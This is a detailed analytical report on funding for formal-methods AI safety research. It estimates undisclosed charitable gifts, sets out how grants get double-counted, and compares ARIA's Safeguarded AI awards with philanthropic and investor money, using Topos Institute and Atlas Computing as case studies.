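Charitable funders have probably given between $0.6m and $4m to formal-methods AI safety beyond the grants identified so far. They may have given up to $5m more through a programme they funded jointly with the US government. Adding up every available record could count some gifts more than once, because a donor, an intermediary and a recipient may each record the same gift.

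### How a gift stays out of sight

If an adviser recommends a small laboratory that writes proof tools and a wealthy client gives it $500,000, neither of them has to publish the gift. If the laboratory is a US charity, it must file a yearly tax return called Form 990, but most charities can keep their donors' names out of the public copy. Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990*, for example, gives one figure of $1,775,919 for all the contributions and grants it received in the year to September 2024. A reader could not identify a $500,000 gift from a total like that.

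Donor-advised funds can also make a donor hard to identify. The donor gives money to a large charity, which holds it in an account until the donor recommends where to send it. The public record then names the charity instead of the donor. Cause IQ, a database of US non-profits, lists $50,000 for Topos from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and names no individual. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an account at the same foundation, so the $50,000 could be part of a grant that the fund has already published, and adding it to the ledger would count it twice. It could also have come from another donor, in which case adding it would fill a gap.

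The amount of general support is public, but its purpose isn't. In the three years to September 2025, Topos recorded only about a fifth of its private income as restricted by donors. The actual share is probably higher, because Topos records a restricted gift as unrestricted if it meets the donor's terms in the same year. Its accounts don't divide research by subject, so outsiders can't tell how much of the unrestricted money paid for work on safe AI.

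Some grants become public late. The preparer of Topos's 2024 return signed it nine and a half months after the financial year ended, and Topos's auditors took eight months over the 2025 accounts. Nearly half of the $6.4m in the ledger dates from 2026, for which most recipients haven't published accounts. Other grants never become public, such as those to Long-Term Future Fund recipients who opted out of its reports.

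Finally, a founder may pay for their own institute, and a summary of tax data may not show this. For example, Grantable, a grant-search website, lists the Beneficial AI Foundation, a likely participant in this field, as having $721,000 in assets at the end of 2024, 41.4% less than a year earlier, and making two grants totalling $360,000 in 2024. The foundation therefore had about $1.23m at the end of 2023, but the summary doesn't name the source of that money or the recipients of the two grants.

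The foundation's full tax return might name its donors. Grantable took its figures from a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, which must publish the names of their main donors and of the organisations they support. But Cause IQ lists the foundation as filing Form 990-EZ, a short return for small charities that can keep their donors private. The foundation may have changed its status, or one of the databases may be wrong. Anyone tracing a founder's gifts would need to check the actual returns.

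### Topos Institute's accounts, line by line

Comparing a recipient's income with its published grants should show how much the grant databases miss. Topos is a good test case because it has years of audited accounts and 12 entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

ProPublica's *Topos Institute* page, which summarises the institute's tax returns, shows $1,775,919 in "contributions" for the year to September 2024. The fund listed $613,000 for Topos in 2024. Someone comparing the two figures would conclude that other donors had given almost $1.2m without disclosing it.

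Most of that gap is government money, which the tax return puts on the same line as gifts. Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* list $980,445 from governments and $795,474 from private sources. That leaves about $182,000 unexplained, less than a sixth of the gap.

This is still unreliable for a single year because the fund's list uses calendar years and Topos's financial year ends in September. The table covers three years, and its latest figures come from Topos Institute's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

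| | Year to Sept 2023 | Year to Sept 2024 | Year to Sept 2025 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grants and gifts | $1,947,939 | $1,775,919 | $2,681,035 | $6,404,893 |
| Government | $871,304 | $980,445 | $1,765,342 | $3,617,091 |
| Private | $1,076,635 | $795,474 | $915,693 | $2,787,802 |
| On the fund's list for that calendar year | $139,000 | $613,000 | $200,000 | $952,000 |
| Private income not on the list | $938,000 | $182,000 | $716,000 | $1,836,000 |

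The fund's list covers only about a third of Topos's private income, leaving a three-year gap of up to $1.8m. The fund also listed $1.05m for Topos in 2022, and Topos would have recorded anything it received after September of that year in its 2023 accounts. If all of it arrived after September, the gap would shrink to about $0.8m.

The gap is best treated as an upper limit on what undisclosed donors gave Topos for AI safety, and the true figure could be zero. Some of the money may have been for other work, since Topos names Mozilla and Chevron among its supporters, and neither is an obvious funder of proofs about AI.

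The sources of Topos's government income have changed too. In the year to September 2024, almost all of it came from US federal agencies. The following year, those agencies provided 34% of Topos's total income, or about $924,000, which leaves about $841,000 from other governments. ARIA probably paid nearly all of that. Topos's UK arm recorded $582,279 of government income, close to the roughly $620,000 grant it signed with ARIA in 2024. On these figures, ARIA gave Topos nearly as much that year as all its private donors together, and anyone who treats the "contributions" line as philanthropy would include ARIA's money.

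Some of Topos Institute's private income could also be counted twice. Its UK body is a subsidiary of its US one, but its *Legal information* describes them as legally independent, which could lead a researcher to add their accounts together. That would give $1,011,818 of private income, about 10% too much, because $96,125 of the $171,464 in private grants that the UK body recorded came from its parent. The consolidated accounts subtract this transfer.

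### Atlas Computing's unnamed donors

Atlas Computing's accounts are more informative than Topos's because they name donors, though sometimes in abbreviated form. The ledger already includes the Schmidt Sciences grant and lists as a possible grant the $805,000 that probably came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Atlas received another $530,000 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and a donor-advised fund, from donors who remain unknown. This is the best evidence of undisclosed donations in this field, because the accounts show that Atlas received the money, and Atlas was working on formal specifications for most of the period.

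Matching pledges can also reveal undisclosed donations. According to Granted AI, a grant-search site that reproduces the Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of its process, a donor can match outside gifts at a rate such as two to one. Topos has a $418,000 matching pledge from 2026. To collect all of it, Topos would have to raise $209,000 elsewhere if the pledge pays $2 for every outside dollar, or $418,000 if it pays $1. If the fund later reports the pledge as paid, other donors must have given Topos money, even if they never disclose it.

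### One dollar in two databases

Regranting is when one funder gives money to another, which passes it on. Both can list the money correctly, so adding their lists together counts it twice.

Regranted money can be counted twice, as with the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021. Bergal and colleagues report that the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and paid out $982,469 to 18 recipients in July. If all of Tallinn's gift went into that payout, adding the two funds' records would give $1.66m, although the recipients got only $982,469. Counting only the money entering the regranting fund, or only the money leaving it, avoids this.

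Even one funder's totals can differ. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0m and paid $12.16m between January 2022 and April 2023, and they give $12.6m as "total grants" for the same period. Mixing one funder's recommendations with another's payments produces a smaller version of the error that comes from comparing a budget with an award.

A grant can appear in three sets of records instead of two when it passes through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money on behalf of others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sent its $2,776,000 for Atlas in 2026 through the US charity Convergent Research. The fund lists the grant, Convergent's tax return should eventually include it as income, and Atlas's accounts should include it again. Adding all three records would give a total of $8.3m instead of $2.8m.

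The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes speculation grants quickly and then funds them retroactively from a later round. In 2023, its partner programme Lightspeed Grants recommended some awards that SFF or a related company had already paid in this way. SFF's total for recommendations credits this money to Lightspeed, while its total for distributions credits it to whoever had already paid it. Each total is correct, but a researcher who takes Lightspeed's figure from the first and SFF's figure from the second will count some grants twice.

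The same could apply to Atlas. If its $805,000 was a speculation grant that the 2026 round repaid, the $2,776,000 would already include it, and adding the two would count it twice. This seems unlikely, because the $805,000 appears to date from 2024.

### Joint funds

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, launched a programme with support from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had a planned budget of about $20m. The donors would record gifts to the NSF, and the NSF would record awards to universities. If the donors paid half, adding the two sets of records would count their $10m twice and give a total of $30m.

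How much of the programme to count is also unclear. The NSF wanted evidence that systems which learn from data are safe, and researchers could provide it through mathematics or experiments. The mathematical projects could pass the middle test or even the narrow one, while the experimental ones would fail both. If donors paid half of the $20m and half of the projects qualify, philanthropy's share would be $5m, nearly as much as the whole ledger. Both fractions are assumptions, so the figure shows only how much the programme could matter. A better estimate would require reading each of the NSF's award descriptions.

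The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar fund, the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund launched in July 2025 with over £15m and has grown to £27m. Its partners include governments, companies and charities. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA joined at the start, and Renaissance Philanthropy joined later. The announcement gives an amount for only one partner, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6m.

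ARIA's records don't show how much it gave. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) mentions a collaboration agreement signed with the institute in July 2025, the month of the launch, but the page describing it gives no sum. ARIA's register for that quarter lists no award to the institute under the Safeguarded AI label. ARIA may have paid under another heading, agreed to pay later, or contributed staff time instead of cash. If AISI and its nine original partners had split the £15m equally, ARIA's share would have been £1.5m. This is a crude guess, but that amount would add only about 2% to the £65m ARIA has awarded for Safeguarded AI.

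The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds both ARIA and AISI, so any cash ARIA gave the fund would appear both in ARIA's accounts and in the £27m. Adding ARIA's spending to the £27m would count that public money twice.

Few of the fund's projects are likely to be about formal methods. It chose 60 from more than 800 applications, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The institute describes three of them. One applies the economics of incentives to AI, and another aims to make the results of training more predictable. The third is LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, so the checker isn't a proof checker.

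LawZero, Bengio's organisation, belongs in the middle count, and this grant is additional to the roughly $30m it raised at its launch. Schmidt Sciences is both a donor to LawZero and a partner in the fund behind this grant, so its money may have reached LawZero by two routes. These are separate gifts, and each should count once. The average grant is at most £450,000, which assumes the whole £27m went to these 60 grants. It is probably less because the institute plans another round.

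### Public money inside charities

ARIA funds many non-profits directly. In 2025–26 it signed agreements worth £221m, and 28.5% of its research awards by value, or roughly £63m, went to non-profits. A researcher who assumes that charities spend only philanthropic money could easily count some of this ARIA funding as philanthropy.

Renaissance Philanthropy runs the AI for Math Fund and also has a contract with ARIA, so its funding is the easiest to count twice by mistake. Nothing in ARIA's records connects the contract with the fund or with proofs about AI. ARIA signed the 36-month contract, worth £13,321,690, with Renaissance Philanthropy's UK company on 1 October 2024, two months before the fund launched. It hired the company as an Activation Partner to provide fellowships, help for new ventures and similar support for turning research into products. ARIA requires its partners to do all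 of this work in the UK and doesn't allow them to put the money into their own venture funds.

Between January and March 2026, ARIA paid four invoices from Renaissance's UK company, totalling £1.54m. It labelled each one "Research Project", though it labelled payments to several other partners "Activation Partner". Someone searching the register for research spending might reasonably assume that Renaissance's invoices were for research.

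Convergent Research has received even more. ARIA gave Convergent's UK company a 36-month grant of £15.4m on 5 March 2026 and a 25-month grant of £7.7m four days later, both for focused research organisations. ARIA had also paid the company £606,416 in January, so there must be an earlier agreement. The register doesn't list the organisations that the grants will create, and as far as the records show, none of the £23.1m is for formal-methods AI safety.

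Convergent Research also appears on the philanthropic side, because its US charity handles the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants to Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies, worth $5.75m together. A search for "Convergent Research" would therefore find both these private grants and ARIA's public grants, which are for unnamed institutes. ARIA's grants went to Convergent's UK company, and there is no sign that any of that money reached Atlas or Oath.

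### How much is missing?

The low estimate includes only documented money that probably paid for relevant work. The high estimate assumes that almost all of the unexplained money also paid for relevant work.

| Source | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Computing's unnamed donors | $0.5m | $0.5m | Atlas's own accounts |
| Topos's private income not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list | $0 | $1.8m | audited accounts for three years |
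| Beneficial AI Foundation | $0 | $1.2m | its assets at the end of 2023 |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants without public reports | $0.1m | $0.5m | $1.41m went to 52 unnamed recipients |
| Total | $0.6m | $4.0m | |

For the Long-Term Future Fund, the low figure assumes 5% of the unreported money was for formal methods, the same share as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The high figure assumes about a third was. The total excludes grants that the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute publish, since anyone can check those.

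The low estimate is more reliable because it consists mostly of money that Atlas certainly received, though some of that money may have paid for Atlas's newer work on launching organisations. The high estimate is probably too high, since it is right only if Mozilla, Chevron and every other unlisted supporter of Topos were paying for AI safety.

The larger uncertainty is whether some donors do not appear in any account. Alex Gerko's $10m for Lean shows that individuals make gifts of this size, and he could have chosen not to announce it. But a large gift is hard to hide for long, because the recipient has to spend it on people. Topos spent $2.46m in the year to September 2025, mostly on salaries. A hidden $10m would fund an organisation that size for about four years, during which it would hire mathematicians, publish papers and probably apply to ARIA. Small hidden gifts to university researchers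 are much more plausible, but 20 gifts of $100,000 would add only $2m.

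## How large is ARIA's funding beside philanthropy's?

ARIA's awards for formal-methods AI safety total about nine times the charitable grants that clearly pass the middle test. The ratio falls to 1.6 if LawZero's founding donations are included, and the charitable total is larger if ARIA's spending so far is used instead of its awards. None of the published estimates of AI safety funding compares the two sides on the same basis.

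### What earlier estimates measured

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, adds up the published grants of the main AI safety funds. It counts only work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting the money twice. For 2023 it gives about $46m from Open Philanthropy, $30m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3m from the Long-Term Future Fund. Companies don't publish grants, so McAleese estimated the size of four companies' safety teams and multiplied it by twice the typical salary, which gave about $32m a year.

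These figures cover AI safety as a whole. McAleese doesn't list verification as a separate category or mention ARIA, although ARIA had signed about £6.4m of Safeguarded AI awards by the time of his update.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists ">$10m" in funding announced for this field in 2023 and 2024. It names the UK government, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Mila/CIFAR as the funders, without dividing the money between them. The figure probably doesn't include ARIA's whole £59m budget, which is far more than $10m. It is close to what ARIA had signed by the end of 2024 (about $8m) plus Jaan Tallinn's $4m for Mila. If those were the main components, ARIA provided about two-thirds of the total, but the review doesn't show its calculation.

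McAleese's later *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people instead of money, and estimates that about 600 work full-time on technical AI safety. Its "Provably safe AI" category has one entry, ARIA, with one person. That is a reasonable count of ARIA's own staff working on it, but ARIA's money also pays people elsewhere. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads, the £14.6m ARIA spent in the year to March 2026 would pay for nearly 100 of them.

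The closest estimate to a comparison is in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post covering 2005 to mid-2026. Its table has 79 grants worth $764m, including $177m from Open Philanthropy, $144m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $74m from ARIA. The charitable funders in the table total $415m, or $5.60 for every dollar from ARIA. But that compares ARIA's programme for one approach with philanthropy for every approach, and the post does not name formal verification as a direction. The $74m is also ARIA's £59m budget converted to dollars, which the post compares with grants that funders have already made, a problem mentioned in its notes.

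A more recent list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, gives estimates for 11 funders that total roughly $550m in 2025. It doesn't include ARIA or separate verification from other work, but it is useful for judging how much charitable money might have gone unnoticed.

### One currency and three counts

The calculations here convert pounds at $1.30. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* uses $1.25, and LawZero's $30m was worth about £22m when it launched, which implies $1.36. Using either rate instead would change the ratios by less than 5%.

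What we count matters much more. All £65.2m of ARIA's awards pass the broad test. The middle count excludes £19.2m of cybersecurity work and about £0.5m for policy, learning theory and AI chips, which leaves £45.5m.

The narrow count for ARIA is about £9.1m:

- £4.8m for the nine teams in the first round of applications
- £0.9m that ARIA later added to one of them, at the University of Birmingham
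- £0.6m for Birmingham's social-science project
- £2.8m for one average-sized cybersecurity project

This assumes that all nine application teams aim to produce a guarantee. If only the Oxford project does, the total is about £4m. If they all do, and if the £5.7m ARIA added to HASH's award was for its application rather than for general tools, the total is about £15m.

ARIA hasn't divided its budget by project, so the table divides the £59m in the same proportions as the awards. Nearly all of ARIA's £16.9m spending passes the middle test, apart from some of the seed grants, because the cybersecurity projects hadn't started by March 2026. Narrow spending can't have been much more than £5.4m, the value of the relevant awards ARIA had signed by early 2025.

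The narrow and middle totals for philanthropy come from the ledger. The broad total adds the AI for Math Fund, Alex Gerko's gift to Lean and the smaller grants for AI chips and agent foundations.

| $ million | Narrow | Middle, without LawZero | Middle, with LawZero | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's budget | 10.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 |
| ARIA's awards | 11.8 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 84.8 |
| ARIA's spending to March 2026 | 7.1 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
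| Charitable grants | 0.035 | 6.4 | 36.4 | 71.8 |

### The ratios

Each ratio below is ARIA's figure divided by the charitable total in the same column. A ratio above 1 means ARIA's figure is larger.

| ARIA ÷ charities | Narrow | Middle, without LawZero | Middle, with LawZero | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | about 300 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Awards | about 340 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Spending to March 2026 | about 200 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

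The narrow column is almost useless as a measure of size because its charitable side is a single $35,000 grant. Another grant of the same size would halve every ratio.

The middle count is a fairer comparison, but its result depends mostly on LawZero, whose $30m is nearly five times all the other charitable funding in that count.

A reader who includes LawZero could be equally lenient with ARIA and accept all its cybersecurity projects as middle-count work. ARIA's awards would then total $84m, and the ratio with LawZero included would be 2.3.

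The broad count is less balanced than it looks. It includes everything ARIA has awarded under one label, but only those charitable grants that came up as borderline cases. The $72m leaves out Lean's other donors, for example. The count also excludes ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which could add $6m to $29m to ARIA's total.

The ratio also depends on the period counted. Starting from 2024 on both sides leaves out the Alignment Research Center's 2022 grants and reduces the charities' total, excluding LawZero, from $6.4m to $3.9m. ARIA's awards are then about 15 times the charities' total, up from 9.3 times. With LawZero included, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 1.7.

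### Why the spending row is misleading

ARIA's budget is 3.5 times its spending. When LawZero is included, that difference is more than enough to change whether ARIA's funding or philanthropy's is larger. But the spending row compares two different things.

If a charity and ARIA each backed a three-year, $3.6m project on 1 January 2026, the charity could pay and list the whole $3.6m at once, while ARIA's accounts would show $300,000 by 31 March.

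McAleese notes that Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate because it often makes large grants that last several years. For example, he counts its $11m grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, entirely in 2021, even though it was meant to last five years. Spread evenly, it would have been $2.2m a year.

To compare spending fairly, we need to know how much the charities' recipients had spent by March 2026. For a rough estimate, we exclude the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026, because the fund wasn't due to announce them until September at the earliest, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. We then assume recipients had spent all of the remaining $3.3m in the ledger.

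LawZero's spending is the larger unknown. LawZero had existed for about ten months by then, so if it spread its $30m evenly over three years, it had spent $8.3m, and the charitable total would be $11.7m. ARIA's $21.9m is 1.9 times that. The charitable total would exceed ARIA's only if LawZero was on pace to spend the $30m in less than about 16 months.

That seems unlikely. McAleese's 2025 headcount lists ten people at LawZero. Even at $600,000 each a year, his highest estimate of cost per employee at AI companies, they would have cost about $5m over that period. LawZero has probably hired more people since then and may spend heavily on computing, but it would have needed to spend almost four times that $5m to put the charities ahead.

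So ARIA has probably spent more than the charities' recipients have, even counting LawZero. The 0.6 in the table comes mostly from when each side records its money.

### How much unseen money would make the two sides equal?

Another way to test the ratios is to ask how much more charitable money would have to exist to cancel ARIA's lead.

| $ million needed to draw level | Narrow | Middle, without LawZero | Middle, with LawZero | Broad |
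|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 11 | 47 | 17 | 5 |
| Awards | 12 | 53 | 23 | 13 |
| Spending to March 2026 | 7 | 16 | charities ahead by 14 | charities ahead by 50 |

Three kinds of uncertain funding could help fill these gaps. The first is $7.9m of grants in the ledger that may qualify. The second is undisclosed donations, which probably total between $0.6m and $4m. The third is the charities' share of the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems. McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $5m of the programme's $20m, so the qualifying philanthropic share would be $5m if every project qualified and $2.5m if half did.

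Counting all of this would add $16.9m to the charitable side. Under the middle count with LawZero, the charitable total would then almost exactly equal ARIA's budget, but ARIA's awards would still exceed it by about $6m, or 11%. Without LawZero, ARIA's awards would be 2.5 times the charitable total.

Coefficient Giving is a much larger possible source of missing grants than the others. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400m. The ledger includes only two small grants from Coefficient Giving. Its average grant in 2025 was about $1.8m, so 13 average-sized grants for formal methods would close the $23m gap on awards.

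The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants give a rough guide to how likely that is. The fund gave $144m between 2020 and 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and another $64m in its main 2026 round. The $5.7m that passes the middle test is 2.7% of that total. If Coefficient Giving spent the same proportion of its $400m on formal methods, it gave about $11m, roughly half of what is needed.

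This estimate could be too high or too low. Coefficient Giving funds a lot of policy work and training, which would reduce the share. Its 2025 request for technical research proposals was worth $40m, and more than half of that would have had to go to formal methods for the request alone to close the gap. But general support for organisations like Atlas Computing could increase the share.

The answer may also change soon. The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1bn on AI safety in 2026. At 2.7%, that would be $27m, more than the $23m gap. But the forecast is a guess, and the bulletin's $30m forecast for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was less than half the total of the fund's main round. ARIA could also sign more awards in that time, since it has a second cybersecurity round under way.

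### Which results survive every choice?

Without LawZero, ARIA is ahead of philanthropy on all three measures under the middle count, whichever exchange rate or starting year is used. Philanthropy would need another $53m in awards to match ARIA, or 13% of Coefficient Giving's estimated spending on AI safety in 2025.

ARIA's lead is smallest on spending. By March 2026, charities had given at most about $17m, including all uncertain and undisclosed money, compared with ARIA's $21.9m. Excluding every seed grant could reduce ARIA's figure to about $16m, putting the charities slightly ahead, but only if every doubtful case were decided against ARIA.

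ARIA also leads on every measure under the narrow count, but its lead reflects how charities describe their grants more than how much they give.

If the middle count includes LawZero, it is unclear whether ARIA or philanthropy provides more. ARIA leads by 1.6 to 1 on awards, but three or four average grants from Coefficient Giving would reverse that if all the uncertain money also counted. The charities lead in published spending figures, while ARIA leads when spending on both sides is measured by work done.

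Under the broad count, ARIA has awarded $13m more than philanthropy. That is only a little more than Gerko's single gift to Lean, so the two totals are too close to rank.

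## What does the ratio show, and what does it leave out?

The ratios cover only ARIA and charitable funders. Two American companies that build AI theorem provers have raised about $484m from investors, roughly three times what ARIA and charitable funders have together awarded under the broad count. Charitable funders also backed one of ARIA's main recipients for four years before ARIA signed its first award. There is very little evidence on whether ARIA's funding has reduced or increased charitable funding.

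### Does the state pay for the field?

Investors are the biggest funders of AI that writes formal proofs. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports that the start-up Axiom Math raised $64m in October 2025. Five months later it raised another $200m at a valuation of $1.6bn, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Its competitor Harmonic has announced rounds of $100m and $120m, and its backers include Vlad Tenev, a founder of the trading app Robinhood. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* says its model produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026)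 reports that Nvidia joined a $120m round in January. This is almost certainly the round Harmonic had already announced, so a list compiled from headlines could easily count it twice.

Other governments also provide funding. DARPA's expMath programme funds AI for mathematics because mathematicians still break large problems into smaller provable steps by hand, which DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* describes as slow and laborious. One of the programme's 13 university-based teams has a $5m contract to build a system on top of proof assistants such as Lean, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math*. If the other 12 teams had contracts of the same size, the programme would total $65m.

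| Source | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | $264m | two funding rounds |
| Harmonic | $220m | two funding rounds |
| ARIA | $84.8m | awards, broad count |
| Charities | $71.8m | grants, broad count |
| DARPA's expMath | $65m | 13 contracts, if all match UCLA's |

The money a company raises is closer to a budget than to an award. Axiom may take years to spend its $264m, and some of it will go on sales staff and offices. Most of Harmonic's work is AI for mathematics, which passes only the broad test.

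Axiom is harder to exclude because, according to SiliconANGLE, it wants to make AI-generated code safe to use, which meets the narrow test. ARIA's narrow awards total $11.8m, so Axiom would match them by spending 6% of its latest round on that goal. It also does other work, including journal papers that pair an ordinary proof with a machine-checked one.

ARIA does pay for work that these companies have less reason to do. Even a good prover would have missed the medicine pump's dose of −20. Somebody has to write the right specification and give the hospital a way to check it, and several of ARIA's teams are working on that. Investors may eventually pay for this work too if customers ask for it.

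DARPA is also testing formal methods on military equipment. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the US Air Force chose its MQ-9 Reaper drone for one such project. Each project will last about 24 months, and DARPA will give seed funding to toolmakers who work with defence contractors. A comparison that counts ARIA's work on Android code should count this too. The two sectors also overlap, since the chief executives of Harmonic and Axiom gave presentations for expMath, according to DARPA's *expMath*.

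The claim that "the state pays for the field" is fair when comparing ARIA with the charities under the middle count, excluding LawZero. It is wrong for theorem proving as a whole, where private investors have put in far more than any government programme listed here.

### Who paid before ARIA?

According to Ammann's programme page, Dalrymple spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. He worked partly in industry before ARIA, and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin at Protocol Labs. The Open Agency Architecture was one of Miyazono's projects there, so a technology company probably paid for some of the early thinking behind Safeguarded AI.

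Charities probably paid for some of it too. Dalrymple also worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round included $240,000 for it. Neither institution has published how much of its money supported either of them, so the ratio can't include it. If charities had paid each of them $100,000 a year for three years, the total would be $600,000. That is less than 1% of what ARIA has since awarded to an agenda the two of them helped to write, so counting it would barely change the ratio.

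The US defence research agency DARPA also funded earlier work on verified software through its HACMS programme, led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA's interview with Dalrymple presents the verified firewall he had in mind as a way to use AI to do what HACMS did, but faster and more cheaply.

The best-documented case is the Topos Institute. Its *Spring 2021 report* (2021) acknowledges support from the US Air Force and the Foundational Questions Institute, a charity. Topos also received in-kind help from the University of Oxford, the company Cambridge Quantum Computing and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that studies AI alignment. More than three years before ARIA gave it any money, Topos was already arguing that precise, controllable languages would reduce the danger of errors in large computer systems, including the danger to "humanity's continued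 existence".

Topos's income was $4.6m over its first four financial years, to September 2023, according to tax data from ProPublica. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1.9m for Topos between 2020 and 2023, about two-fifths of that income. The fund's share was probably higher at the start, because the oldest defence grant in Topos's 2024 audit began two weeks before the end of the institute's first financial year.

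ARIA has since signed about £5.5m of awards with Topos's UK and US branches, an eighth of everything it had signed for the programme by June 2026. Without the earlier donations, ARIA might have had no such institute to fund. Most of ARIA's theory teams, however, work at universities, and many of their mathematicians would have had salaries even without donors who cared about AI safety.

### Three payers at the Topos Institute

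The Topos Institute's older and latest accounts show how its income changed when ARIA began funding it. Almost all the money in the "other governments" column probably came from ARIA.

| Year to September | US government | Other governments | Private | Other income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.87m | about $0 | $1.08m | $0.03m | $1.97m |
| 2024 | $0.98m | about $0 | $0.80m | $0.05m | $1.83m |
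| 2025 | $0.92m | $0.84m | $0.92m | $0.04m | $2.72m |

By 2025, each of the three main sources provided about a third of Topos's funding. Over the three years, the US government paid Topos $2.8m, more than three times what ARIA paid. None of that money is in the middle count, though it supported some of the same mathematicians.

Each funder paid for something different. Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* lists $978,619 from the US Department of Defense in the year to September 2024. Four Air Force grants for basic research provided $619,316 of it. The other $359,303 came through the University of Florida and was probably DARPA's, because it was listed under a federal heading that DARPA uses. This money is closely supervised. The auditors questioned $3,494 of costs that year, including the tax on a purchase of two items, and Topos had to write a plan to prevent it from happening again.

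Donors mostly let Topos decide how to spend their gifts. In the same year, its costs exceeded the defence money by about $923,000, and private gifts covered most of the difference. The institute's tax return lists research, workshops, a free textbook and a YouTube channel with over 12,500 subscribers. The return doesn't show which funder paid for what, but a defence research contract is unlikely to cover outreach like this.

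Topos Institute's *Team* acknowledges two of these donors, Wesley Phoa and Blake Borgeson, who both appear as board members in the institute's tax filings. Gifts from them would explain part of the private income that isn't on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. The page also names Atlas Computing as a source of grants. Atlas depends largely on charitable money, so the upper estimate of undisclosed gifts to Topos may include dollars already in the ledger under Atlas.

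Tallinn granted $300,000 for CatColab before ARIA made the software part of Safeguarded AI. If both awards that Topos signed in summer 2025 were for CatColab, ARIA has put in about $3.4m, 11 times as much. Someone who saw only the larger sum would credit ARIA with the project. Longterm Wiki, an online database of grants, wrongly dates ARIA's CatColab award to January 2024, over a year before ARIA opened the call for that strand of Safeguarded AI. Readers who rely on that date could conclude that Tallinn followed ARIA.

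### Did ARIA displace charitable money or attract it?

To show that ARIA displaced or attracted charitable funding for formal methods, we would need to estimate how much charities would have given without it. We can't work that out from the grants made before and after 2024.

Excluding LawZero and the Alignment Research Center, the dated grants that pass the middle test rise from nothing before 2024 to $3.0m in 2026. Nearly all of the increase is one grant to Atlas, so it is weak evidence that ARIA's funding attracted philanthropic money.

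The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to Topos look more like displacement. They averaged $484,000 a year from 2020 to 2023 and $213,000 a year in 2025 and 2026. But the fall came in 2023, when the fund listed only $139,000, and ARIA's first programme directors didn't join until October of that year. If Topos collects all of its $418,000 matching pledge from 2026, the later average rises to about $420,000, which makes the fall much smaller.

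The institute's accounts don't fit displacement well either. Private income fell by a quarter in the year to September 2024, when ARIA had only just signed its first grants, and rose by 15% the following year, when ARIA's money began to arrive in quantity. Donors could have cut back in anticipation, since ARIA opened its first call in April 2024. But *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* still included Topos, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund evidently didn't think ARIA had met all of Topos's needs.

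There is good reason to expect some displacement at individual organisations, because the fund's assessors expect each further dollar to be worth less to an applicant. An assessor who knows that ARIA is paying for CatColab should therefore value the next dollar for it less. The money saved goes to other applicants, which may include another formal-methods group, so ARIA could displace a donor from Topos without reducing the field's total funding.

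The cancelled £18m award might have provided the best evidence that ARIA's funding attracts other money, since ARIA expected the winner to seek outside funding too. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project brought ARIA and Schmidt Sciences into one fund, but Schmidt Sciences might have joined without ARIA.

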